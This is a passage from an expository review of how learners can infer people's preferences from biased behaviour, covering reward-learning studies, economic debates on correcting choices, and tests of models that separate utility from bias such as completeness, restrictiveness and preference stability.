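Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained almost no information (0.004 on a logarithmic scale). A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes overtook by leaving the road, depending on how much they valued speed. The learner then gained 0.696, about as much as it would from a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely.

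The benefit depends on having the right model. When the learner treated biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. Getting the type of bias right was often enough. For example, when the person was looking only a few steps ahead, a learner that assumed steep discounting still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

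Shah and colleagues found much less harm when their exact planner ignored the biases of noiseless demonstrators. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups measured success. Chan and colleagues scored the probability that the learner assigned to the true reward function, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Shah and colleagues scored the reward earned by acting on the inference, and a wrong reward function can still lead to actions that earn high reward. Both groups used simulated people for these comparisons.

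### Where the missing assumption could come from

People's judgements about each other are one possible source of the assumptions a learner needs. When a chess player leaves a queen undefended, onlookers assume that the player made a mistake, not that they wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to the onlookers too. If people agree about such cases, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone, and a learner could use those assumptions. Evans and colleagues' lunch experiments suggest that these judgements could be collected by asking people to explain what someone else did.

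People's judgements of behaviour vary, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In Slovic and Tversky's study of the Allais problem, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared judgements are therefore a better guide to blunders at chess than to choices between gambles. Even where people agree, the assumption they share could be wrong.

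Another option is to learn the planner from tasks where the goal is already known, as Shah and colleagues did in one version of their method. The learner must still assume that people plan the same way in other tasks, because a planner that chose well in the known-goal tasks and perversely everywhere else would also fit all the data. This assumption is much weaker than assuming a particular bias, and researchers can partly test it by checking whether a planner learned from some known-goal tasks predicts behaviour in others.

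It is harder to find tasks where the goal is really known. A player told to land a spacecraft may prefer to crash it for fun. Chan and colleagues explain that asking people for their true rewards does not solve the problem, because researchers would have to make assumptions about the biases in the answers. This is partly why they used simulated people.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also separate explanations that fit the same choice. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning she stays in and the better hand wins. Her call fits two goals that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence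 that he has the better hand.

If Alice were a computer program, we could inspect it to see whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would answer the question only if the parts labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" really represented those things. Researchers looking for preferences in a human brain would have the same problem, without any labels. They would need a theory of which brain activity represents a want, and they could not use Alice's choices to check that theory.

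What people say about themselves is also evidence, but speech is itself behaviour. The smoker's statement "I want to quit" could express a preference, or it could be a polite habit with no effect on the next cigarette. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an online essay, points out that an AI system could take either people's statements or their actions as their true preferences, depending on its model of human rationality. The essay proposes that something should count as a bias only if the person, at some level, agrees that it is one. An assistant following this rule would favour the smoker's wish to quit, but only by assuming that the smoker means it and that the wish should take priority over the habit.

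## Which departures from rational choice count as mistakes

Relying on the smoker's own agreement that a craving is a bias is only one possible standard for correcting choices. Economists and philosophers have proposed several others, which give different verdicts on cases like these:

- Ruth refuses an operation because she believes it kills 10% of patients. The true figure is 1%.
- Omar turns down a coin toss that would win him $110 or lose him $100, because he hates losing money.
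- Lena takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, although she would wait the extra day if both payments were a month away.

### Consistency

One standard is consistency with the axioms of rational choice. Ruth's refusal meets it, because refusing could be the best way for her to get what she wants if the operation really killed one patient in ten. The standard therefore misses the clearest mistake of the three. Omar's refusal, taken alone, doesn't violate any axiom either. Lena's two preferences do conflict, if we assume that a day's delay should always reduce value by the same proportion. But she could remove the conflict either by waiting for the $110 now or by refusing to wait in a month's time, and the standard gives no reason to choose one over the other.

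Loss aversion raises the same difficulty. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug first and then said at which prices they would sell it. Every student could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Having just received a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

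Some mistakes can be identified using an outside measure. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if it pays more than it needs to for the same energy, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the household thinks of them. Ruth's belief can similarly be checked against the true death rate, but there is no comparable measure for ranking a mug against $5.

### What a fully informed person would want

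In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a broader standard. A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs or careless thinking. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi held that a person's good depends on their true preferences.

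Harsanyi's definition works well for Ruth, who would presumably accept the operation if she knew the death rate. Omar already knows everything about the coin. Whether careful reasoning would remove his dislike of losses depends on whether that dislike is an error, which is what the definition was meant to settle. Lena's true preference might be to wait, if the prospect of immediate money puts her in a poor state of mind for choosing, but the definition doesn't specify which states of mind are good enough.

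Philosophers have also doubted that full information is a good guide to what benefits someone. David Sobel argued in 1994 that comparing whole lives would require knowing what each is like from the inside, and that nobody could hold all that knowledge at once. Suppose someone compares life in a secluded religious community with life in a large city. Part of what it is like to grow up in the community is not knowing the alternatives, so a person who vividly remembers the city can't have that experience. If they forgot the city first, they would lose the information they need for the comparison.

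Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that absorbing so much information could change a person's character as well as their knowledge. If so, it is unclear why the informed person's wants should determine what is good for the original one. Some philosophers respond by asking what the informed person would want for their uninformed self. This avoids some odd results. For example, someone who knows how every detective novel ends may not want to read one, but could still recommend one to their uninformed self. But the uninformed person still needs a reason to treat this advice as their own view.

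These objections matter less for small corrections. Ruth needs to learn only one number, and learning it won't turn her into someone else.

### Respecting choices unless the situation was flawed

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method for judging people's welfare from their actual choices. As Infante and colleagues explain, it describes each choice by the objects on offer and by its "ancillary conditions". These are features that may affect the choice but are treated by a planner as irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as where a cafeteria displays its cakes. If someone chooses fruit over cake wherever the cakes are displayed, the planner concludes that fruit is better for them, but if the choice changes with the display, the planner draws no conclusion.

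The planner can then discard choices made in "suspect" conditions, in which the person could not attend to the information, process it properly or carry out their decision. The evidence that conditions were suspect should not depend on whether the planner likes the choice. For example, if a comprehension test showed that Ruth had misread the death rate, the planner could discard her refusal and wait for her to choose again after reading it correctly.

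Suppose someone values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. They would take the mug over $3 and take $8 over the mug, whether or not they already owned it. At $5, they would keep a mug they owned but would take the money over a mug they didn't own. Bernheim and Rangel's method therefore does not rank the mug against amounts between $3.12 and $7.12. Owning a mug doesn't stop anyone from understanding the offer, so the planner has no grounds for discarding either answer.

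The method also leaves the planner to decide what counts as an ancillary condition and how impaired a person must be before their choice stops counting. Lena's case depends on both decisions. In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel modelled addiction as a switch between a "cold" mode, in which a person can plan, and a "hot" mode, in which cues trigger automatic responses. Evidence of a hot mode could justify discarding the smoker's choices when cigarettes are within reach. Such evidence would be harder to find for someone who takes $100 today.

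### The inner rational agent

Other economists try to fill the gaps by reconstructing what a person would have preferred without errors of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, compare people's decisions with those they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's correction of patients' answers applies the same idea statistically.

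Infante and colleagues argue that purification relies on an implausible picture of the mind. Their argument has five steps.

1. Advocates of purification present purified preferences as the person's own judgements. If they had an objective measure of well-being, they could use it directly and would not need to ask what anyone would choose.
2. A planner can use these preferences as a standard only if they rank the options and do not change with irrelevant features of the situation. If they depended on where the cake was, they could not help the cafeteria decide where to put it.
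3. Because the judgements are subjective, no outside ranking, such as price, guarantees that they will be consistent.
4. The person must therefore have some way of reasoning that would produce complete and consistent preferences if nothing interfered. Infante and colleagues call this the inner rational agent and compare human psychology, on this picture, to a shell around it.
5. Psychology provides no evidence for such an agent. Consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do, and advocates of purification don't give one.

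If they are right, removing someone's errors may not reveal a consistent preference.

A defender might identify the inner agent with "System 2", the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic "System 1". Infante and colleagues respond that reflective thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and seems mainly to support it. They see no obvious reason to expect reflective thinking to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

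They also describe a man called Joe, who chooses whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Unless there is a correct formula for trading health against enjoyment, he may conclude that neither is better overall. He still feels drawn to the more prominent item and breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it, so his choice can depend on the display, just as Joe's does.

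Infante and colleagues apply a similar objection to the correction for probability weighting. Someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance will presumably say so when asked. Prospect theory may describe their choices as if they had used a different number, but that doesn't show they have a false belief like Ruth's.

One of the two main replies in defence of purification draws on Hausman's view that preferences are judgements based on reasons, and are evidence about well-being rather than what it consists of. On this view, an economist could discount preferences distorted by inattention or addiction because they are poor evidence, without claiming that a complete ranking lies underneath. Hausman accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. In *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to his comments, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully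 endorse the approach they criticise.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* gives the other reply. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A purified preference can then be one that is structurally rational, even if no process inside the person would produce it, so no inner agent is needed. However, valuing the mug at $3.12 in both situations is as coherent as valuing it at $7.12 in both, so the economist needs some other reason to choose between them.

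Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A researcher modelling where people live and work may have to pick one address for someone with two homes. This makes the data fit the model but doesn't reveal where the person really lives. Similarly, a doctor who has to decide for an unconscious patient could adjust the patient's inconsistent survey answers to fit expected utility, without having to claim that the result was what the patient wanted all along.

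### Caution that is not an error

Even if people did have purified preferences, these might not follow expected utility theory. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to better and worse outcomes, even if they agree about how good and how likely those outcomes are. For a gamble with two outcomes, she calculates

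risk-weighted utility = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious and gives less weight to the chance of doing better.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as an ordinary one and think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Suppose a table at the fashionable restaurant is worth 2.5, the ordinary restaurant 1, and failing to get a table 0. Nate weights probabilities by r(p) = p, so he values the attempt at 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 and tries the fashionable restaurant. Kate uses r(p) = p², which makes the attempt worth only 0.25 × 2.5, or about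 0.63, to her, so she goes to the ordinary one.

Kate's formula also reproduces Allais's result. In the version that Clatterbuck and colleagues use, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. With more than two outcomes, Buchak multiplies each step up in utility by r of the chance of getting at least that much. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2, the certain million is worth 1 and the first gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.1², or about 0.99. The 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.020, and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.012. Both common choices follow from the same utilities and the same attitude to risk.

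For gains, this calculation has the same form as probability weighting in cumulative prospect theory. We therefore can't tell from Kate's choices alone whether she misjudges probabilities or understands them and is cautious, and Clatterbuck and colleagues note that these explanations are difficult to separate. Asking her how likely she is to get a table would help, because if she says 50%, she has no false belief to correct.

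Defenders of expected utility theory argue that rationality requires obeying its axioms, and that people who follow the theory do better in the long run. If Kate faced the same choice on 100 evenings, the fashionable restaurant would give her a total of about 125 and the ordinary one 100. This long-run advantage is a good reason for her to reconsider a habit, but a weaker reason for someone making a single choice, such as whether to have an operation.

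### Whether people correct their own choices

Another way to identify mistakes is to show people that their choices conflict and let them decide whether they made an error. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed a version of expected utility theory, made the usual inconsistent choices when he first saw Allais's problem. He then rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 tickets and saw that, in each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same under both options. Both choices then depended only on whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he changed the choice that conflicted with this preference and said he had corrected an error.

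Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but doubt that it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend Savage's reasoning against one philosophical objection, but argue that his reasoning doesn't support economists' claims to identify the latent preferences of people who violate the axioms.

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do as Savage did. Their subjects made a choice, were given arguments for the opposite choice, and then chose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common response. These choices were hypothetical, but *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (Humphrey and Kruse, 2024) found the same persistence among 147 people who had a financial incentive to choose what they preferred.

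Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different result by asking people about the axioms first. For each of six axioms, their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, decided whether to have a choice made automatically by applying the axiom or to make it themselves. For example, someone who selected transitivity and preferred gamble A to B and B to C would automatically get A rather than C. Participants then made 33 choices among gambles, many of which had led people to violate the axioms in earlier studies. Finally, the researchers showed them each conflict between their own choices and an axiom they had selected. Participants could drop the axiom, change their choices, do both or leave the conflict alone. A randomly selected decision determined their pay.

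Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time. Those who selected an axiom violated it about as often as those who didn't. In 468 cases, participants' choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of these cases, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. The table omits the few remaining cases, in which they made some other change.

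| Axiom | Changed choices to fit | Dropped axiom | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: make the same choice each time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you didn't choose makes no difference | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: changing a part that both gambles share makes no difference | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third one makes no difference | 34% | 16% | 47% |
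| Dominance: choose the gamble with the better chance of exceeding any given prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the revisions as corrected mistakes. The result for irrelevant alternatives suggests that people influenced by a decoy, like the phone shoppers, might often want to correct their choice. Unresolved conflicts are harder to interpret because some participants may not have understood the more complicated axioms or may have been tired.

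People might also have accepted the axioms because they felt pressure to agree with the experimenter. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom. Under one such rule, someone who preferred A to B and B to C would choose C over A. Participants selected these opposite rules only about 10% of the time. When they resolved a conflict between one of these rules and their choices, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases, compared with 79% for the real axioms.

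This check is less reassuring for independence, the axiom that Allais's problem tests. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people. When people's choices conflicted with independence after they had selected it as a rule, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time. People who had selected the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that rule equally often. People may therefore have been following whatever rule they had selected. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices than to drop independence (36% versus 17%). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either.

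In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) tested four axioms, leaving out the implausible rules that had been criticised for making the real axioms look better by comparison. They let people revise every relevant choice, whether or not it conflicted with an axiom. They counted a violation as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and ultimately rejected it. Of the violations with a clear interpretation, nearly 70% were intentional. Intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except dominance.

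The gambles in this experiment were deliberately chosen to give people a reason to violate the axioms. In one problem, both gambles had a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first had a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%. The first is better by the dominance axiom. But the same random number determined both payoffs, and for 20 of the 100 possible numbers the first gamble paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who wanted to avoid the regret of missing that €30 might choose the second. This design makes intentional violations more likely, just as the implausible rules in the earlier experiment may have made the axioms more attractive.

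Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball found support for the axioms in a more familiar setting. They surveyed 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments and showed them where their choices were inconsistent. When the students reconsidered, their choices were on average more consistent with almost all the axioms.

Whether people see a violation as a mistake thus depends on the axiom and on how researchers present it. The experiments don't justify treating every departure from expected utility as an error. They also provide little evidence about Omar or Lena, because neither Nielsen and Rehbeck nor Herweg and colleagues offered people gambles in which they could lose money or choices between earlier and later payments.

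### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which may not be comparable on a single scale. Someone deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near an ill parent may have no settled ranking for a model to discover. Expected utility theory also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, since a wish to harm others can be consistent.

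Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. They think a general-purpose assistant should instead follow standards for a good assistant, negotiated by the people with a stake in them. Such an assistant might tell Ruth the true death rate because keeping people informed is part of its role, without needing a model of her latent utility to justify this.

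People would still have to agree on how an assistant should treat Omar's dislike of losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest two models for AI agents that act on someone's behalf. A proxy reproduces the user's attitude to risk, while developers set or tightly limit how an off-the-shelf tool handles risk. A proxy for Omar would turn down the coin toss, but a tool designed to maximise average winnings would accept it.

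### Correcting the means or replacing the end

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Sunstein and Thaler consider some of it unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. They say they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues contrast this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child wants the chocolate and would enjoy it, so the parent is putting the child's health ahead of the child's wishes rather than correcting a mistake.

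A correction is easier to justify when it helps a person achieve their own end than when it replaces that end with another. Ruth presumably wants to recover and has misjudged how likely the operation is to kill her. Telling her the true figure helps her choose how to pursue that end and, unlike operating without her agreement, leaves the decision with her. Hausman and Brynn Welch make a similar distinction between rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their decisions, and exploiting flaws in their thinking to steer them. If Ruth understands the 1% risk and still refuses, she may simply be cautious, and an adviser who overruled her would be imposing a different attitude to risk.

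Whether Omar is making a mistake when he refuses the coin toss depends on why he refuses it. An adviser could tell him that 100 such tosses would win him $500 on average, with about a 31% chance of losing money overall. If all he wants is more money in the long run, he may decide that refusing every toss is a poor way to get it. But if avoiding losses matters to him in itself, a model that removes his loss aversion replaces his goal with a different one.

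If Lena always preferred to have money a day sooner, making her wait would also replace her goal with a different one, but her actual preferences conflict. If she plans to wait and asks for help keeping to the plan, an assistant that helps is serving a goal she has chosen. If she doesn't ask, the assistant has to decide which of her preferences to treat as hers.

Infante and colleagues think it may be reasonable to model drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit as far-sighted planners in conflict with automatic impulses. They are more sceptical of applying this model to everyday inconsistencies. The smoker, who wants to quit and regrets smoking, resembles those drug users, but someone who takes $100 today and never regrets it does not.

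## How hybrid models are tested

To correct how someone pursues a goal without replacing the goal, an adviser has to know which parts of their behaviour reflect it. Nobody can observe a person's latent utility, so researchers use indirect tests to check whether a hybrid model has separated it correctly from bias. A model can pass several of these tests and still lead to the wrong advice.

### Two models that predict equally well

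Suppose Mira values a ticket with a 50% chance of $100 at $25. More generally, she values a chance p of any prize at p² times the prize. Prospect theory allows two explanations:

- Misweighting: each dollar is worth the same to her, but she treats a probability p as if it were p². The ticket is then worth 0.25 × 100 = $25.
- Diminishing value: she weighs probabilities correctly, but her utility for money is its square root. The ticket then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, which is also the utility of $25.

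The two models assign the same dollar value to every ticket with a single prize. If they also add the same random error to these values, they give the same probability to each of her choices, so they get the same score on any measure of accuracy.

Now someone offers Mira the ticket or $40. Both models predict that she will take the $40. An adviser who trusts the misweighting model would tell her to take the ticket, which is worth $50 to her once she weighs the chance correctly, while one who trusts the diminishing-value model would tell her that she is right to take the $40.

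A ticket with two prizes would help distinguish the two models. If a coin toss pays either $100 or $36, the misweighting model gives a value of 36 + 0.25 × 64 = $52, and the diminishing-value model gives (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6)² = $64. But even if Mira says $52, she may understand the odds and be cautious, like Kate choosing a restaurant, in which case there is no mistake to correct.

### What each test shows

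Researchers use seven main kinds of test. Reflective endorsement, in the last row, means that a person accepts a corrected preference as their own after considering it.

| Test | What researchers do | What passing shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of unseen choices | Fit the model to some choices and forecast others of the same kind | The model captures regularities in choices of that kind | The division between utility and bias |
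| Transfer to new settings | Fit the model in one setting and forecast choices in another | What the model carries over is stable across the two settings | A bias may carry over as well as a want |
| Recovery of a planted utility | Simulate people with a known utility and bias, then try to infer the utility | The method works, with that much data, on people who choose as the simulation assumes | Real people may choose differently |
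| Agreement with outside judges | Ask other people to explain the same behaviour | The model interprets behaviour as people ordinarily do | The judges may share the model's mistake |
| Stability on repeated questioning | Ask the same question on different occasions | The answer reflects more than a passing mood | A bias can be stable too |
| Process fidelity | Compare the model's steps with other evidence of how people decide, such as explanations or response times | The model follows the steps people take | People may not want an adviser to follow those steps |
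| Reflective endorsement | Show people the corrected preference and let them accept or reject it | They accept it as their own | They may be deferring to the researcher, or may later change their minds |

Both models of Mira's preferences would pass the prediction test on single-prize tickets. If she gave the same answers every week, her choices would also pass the stability test, whichever model was right. A transfer test on two-prize tickets could separate the models because they predict different choices for those tickets.

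Researchers can easily overrate a model's success in recovering simulated people's preferences. Suppose they simulate 1,000 people who misweight probabilities in the way Mira might, then fit the misweighting model to their choices among single-prize tickets. The model will correctly infer that each dollar is worth the same to them. But if Mira's utility is really the square root of money, the model will fit her choices just as well and infer the wrong utility. The simulation shows that the method works for people who misweight probabilities, but it provides no evidence that Mira is one of them.

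A harder test is to simulate a bias that the model does not assume. Chan and colleagues did this by simulating short-sighted or optimistic people and treating them as noisily rational. This measures the damage from a wrong assumption, but only for the biases researchers think to simulate. Evans and colleagues instead compared a model with outside judges in the lunch experiments. This method does not require a simulated bias, but it tests the model against other people's guesses.

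### How much of the predictable variation a model captures

Even as a measure of prediction, an accuracy score means little without knowing how accurate a model could have been. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be strikingly good for forecasting whether a share price will rise, but extremely poor for forecasting the movement of the Earth. They propose a measure called completeness:

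completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a crude rule that any sensible theory should beat. The lowest achievable error is the error left after making the best possible use of the same information. A theory with a completeness of 25% reduces the naive error by a quarter of the difference between the two.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who had stated the sure amount they found as good as each of 50 gambles. The naive rule predicted each gamble's average payoff and had a mean squared error of 103.81. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers used a lookup table, which predicts the average answer that other students gave to the same gamble. Its error was 65.58. Prospect theory had an error of 67.38, so its completeness was

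(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23 = 95%

Expected utility theory had an error of 99.67, which made it only 11% complete.

Prospect theory's typical error was still about 8 units of money, the square root of 67.38. The lookup table's error was nearly as large, because students gave different answers to the same gamble and each rule made one forecast for everyone. A completeness of 95% therefore means prospect theory described the average student well. An adviser who wants to know what one student prefers needs to explain the differences between students, which this measure treats as irreducible.

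*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) concludes that when a model is almost complete, new formulas based on the same information cannot improve its predictions much, so researchers need to measure something new. For the gambles, Fudenberg and colleagues suggest grouping people by their response times or their answers to other questions.

Completeness also depends on which questions the researchers ask. In another test by Fudenberg and colleagues, a theory of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete for one set of games and 97% complete for another, in which one simple strategy had a much higher expected payoff than the others. They also split the data by answer rather than by question, so each gamble or game could appear in both the training and test data. The results therefore measure how well a theory predicts new answers to questions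 it was trained on. It is harder to predict answers to new questions, as competitors had to do in the contest that BEAST-GB won.

### Whether the model could have fitted anything

A theory may be nearly complete because it describes people well or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any answers. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) distinguish these explanations with a measure called restrictiveness. They generate random sets of answers that meet only basic conditions, such as giving a better gamble at least as high a value as a worse one. They fit the theory to each set as closely as possible, then divide its remaining error by the naive rule's error. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. It is 0 if the theory can fit every random set perfectly and 1 if the theory never improves on the naive rule.

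One test used the 25 gambles from the Zurich data that involved only gains, along with 100 sets of randomly generated answers. The table compares four versions of prospect theory. The curve of the value function has one adjustable parameter, and probability weighting has either one or two.

| What the model can adjust | Completeness on real answers | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value curve and two weighting parameters | 95% | 0.29 |
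| Value curve and one weighting parameter | 84% | 0.43 |
| Two weighting parameters only | 91% | 0.49 |
| Value curve only | 18% | 0.81 |

The full version has a restrictiveness of 0.29, so its average completeness on random answers is 71%. This makes its 95% completeness on real answers much less impressive than if the theory fitted random answers badly. The theory has only three parameters, so counting them would not have revealed this flexibility.

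The version with probability weighting alone is nearly as complete as the full one and rules out much more. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the weighting parameters are more useful than the value curve. An adviser using a hybrid model that treats probability weighting as a bias would discard the weighting and keep the value curve as the latent utility, even though the value curve contributes little to the predictions in these data.

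Of the two explanations for Mira's case, misweighting resembles a model with weighting alone, and diminishing value resembles a model with a value curve alone. The students' answers clearly favour weighting on average, but Mira may differ from the average student, and a good fit does not show that the weighting is a mistake.

Restrictiveness depends on how researchers generate the random answers. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied the distribution of these answers, the full version's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. It was 0.50 for gambles with three possible outcomes, so the theory is less flexible for those gambles.

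Both measures evaluate a theory at its best-fitting parameters. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead proposes probabilistic completeness, which takes into account how plausible each set of parameters is under the theory. A theory that allows many badly fitting parameter values gets a lower score. This is closer to the situation of an analyst who must advise a new patient using parameters estimated elsewhere and cannot choose the best ones afterwards.

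### Whether people give the same answer twice

All these measures assume that people have stable preferences to predict. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption while collecting the kidney-allocation choices that Cousins and colleagues later modelled. They showed participants the same six pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions, changing the order of the patients and of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

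For each pair of patients, the researchers measured stability as the percentage of times a participant chose the patient they favoured more often. In the larger study, with 52 participants, average stability was at least 99% for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% for three controversial pairs. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who tossed a coin 20 times would average about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

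Haste does not seem to explain the changes. In one controversial pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Participants also changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested they gave the two patients similar priority, as noisy rationality predicts. This evidence is partly circular, because the researchers estimated those priorities from data that included the unstable answers.

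Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' recommendations for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, although models of this type predicted participants' choices with 89% accuracy. An assistant's recommendations would therefore depend partly on which session it was trained on.

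About half of that disagreement seems to come from fitting a model to a single session's answers rather than from a change in the person. When the researchers simulated deciders who followed one rule without error, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But the researchers fitted those models to all of each person's sessions, and the extra data probably made the strangers look more alike.

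Bias parameters can be even less stable than choices. Suppose Mira values a 50% chance of $100 at $30 one week and $20 the next. To fit her answers, the misweighting model has to replace p² with p^1.74 in the first week and p^2.32 in the second, and the value it predicts for a 10% chance of $1,000 falls from $18 to $5. Discount rates can shift in the same way. Someone who finds $60 today as good as $100 in 30 days has a hyperbolic discount rate k of 0.022 per day, but if their answer changes to $40 the following week, k rises to 0.05. Since the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study often valued the same gambles differently in a later session, an adviser should be wary of a personal bias estimate based on a few answers.

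A person can have a settled view and still give unstable answers. For example, someone who considers two patients equally deserving may choose a different one each time without changing their mind. Boerstler and colleagues note that the choice matters to the patients even if it doesn't matter to the person choosing, and recommend repeating difficult questions on different days before basing important policies on the answers.

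### What interviews reveal that accuracy hides

Asking someone the same question repeatedly shows whether their choice lasts, but not why they made it. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. The participants discussed which features of a patient mattered, then explained their choices between three pairs of patients.

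Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Some ignored small differences, such as two years on the waiting list. One person looked first at the years of life each patient would gain and considered dependants only if those numbers were close. Another gave each patient a point for every advantage and then put more weight on the most important ones. Several people based difficult choices on a single feature, but they picked different ones.

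Knowing why people use a rule can matter as much as knowing the rule. Several participants counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and participants who saw waiting time as a measure of suffering often based their threshold on that figure. A model fitted to their choices might treat the threshold as part of their values, but the threshold depends on a belief about survival. Participants might change it if they learned that patients live longer.

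Drinking is a clearer example of how models can be equally accurate but give opposite advice. Some participants gave lower priority to patients who drank because they expected them to take poor care of a new kidney. Others thought patients should be held responsible for their drinking. If a study describes only how much each patient used to drink, both reasons can produce the same choices and the same negative weight. But if a patient has permanently stopped drinking, someone concerned about the new kidney has no reason to hold the drinking against them, while someone concerned about responsibility still does. Even perfect predictions of both people's original choices would not show which advice to give.

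Interviews also record changes of mind that a fitted model would treat as noise. Four participants revised their opinions while explaining them. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Six said they were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decisions.

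### Whether people can report how they decide

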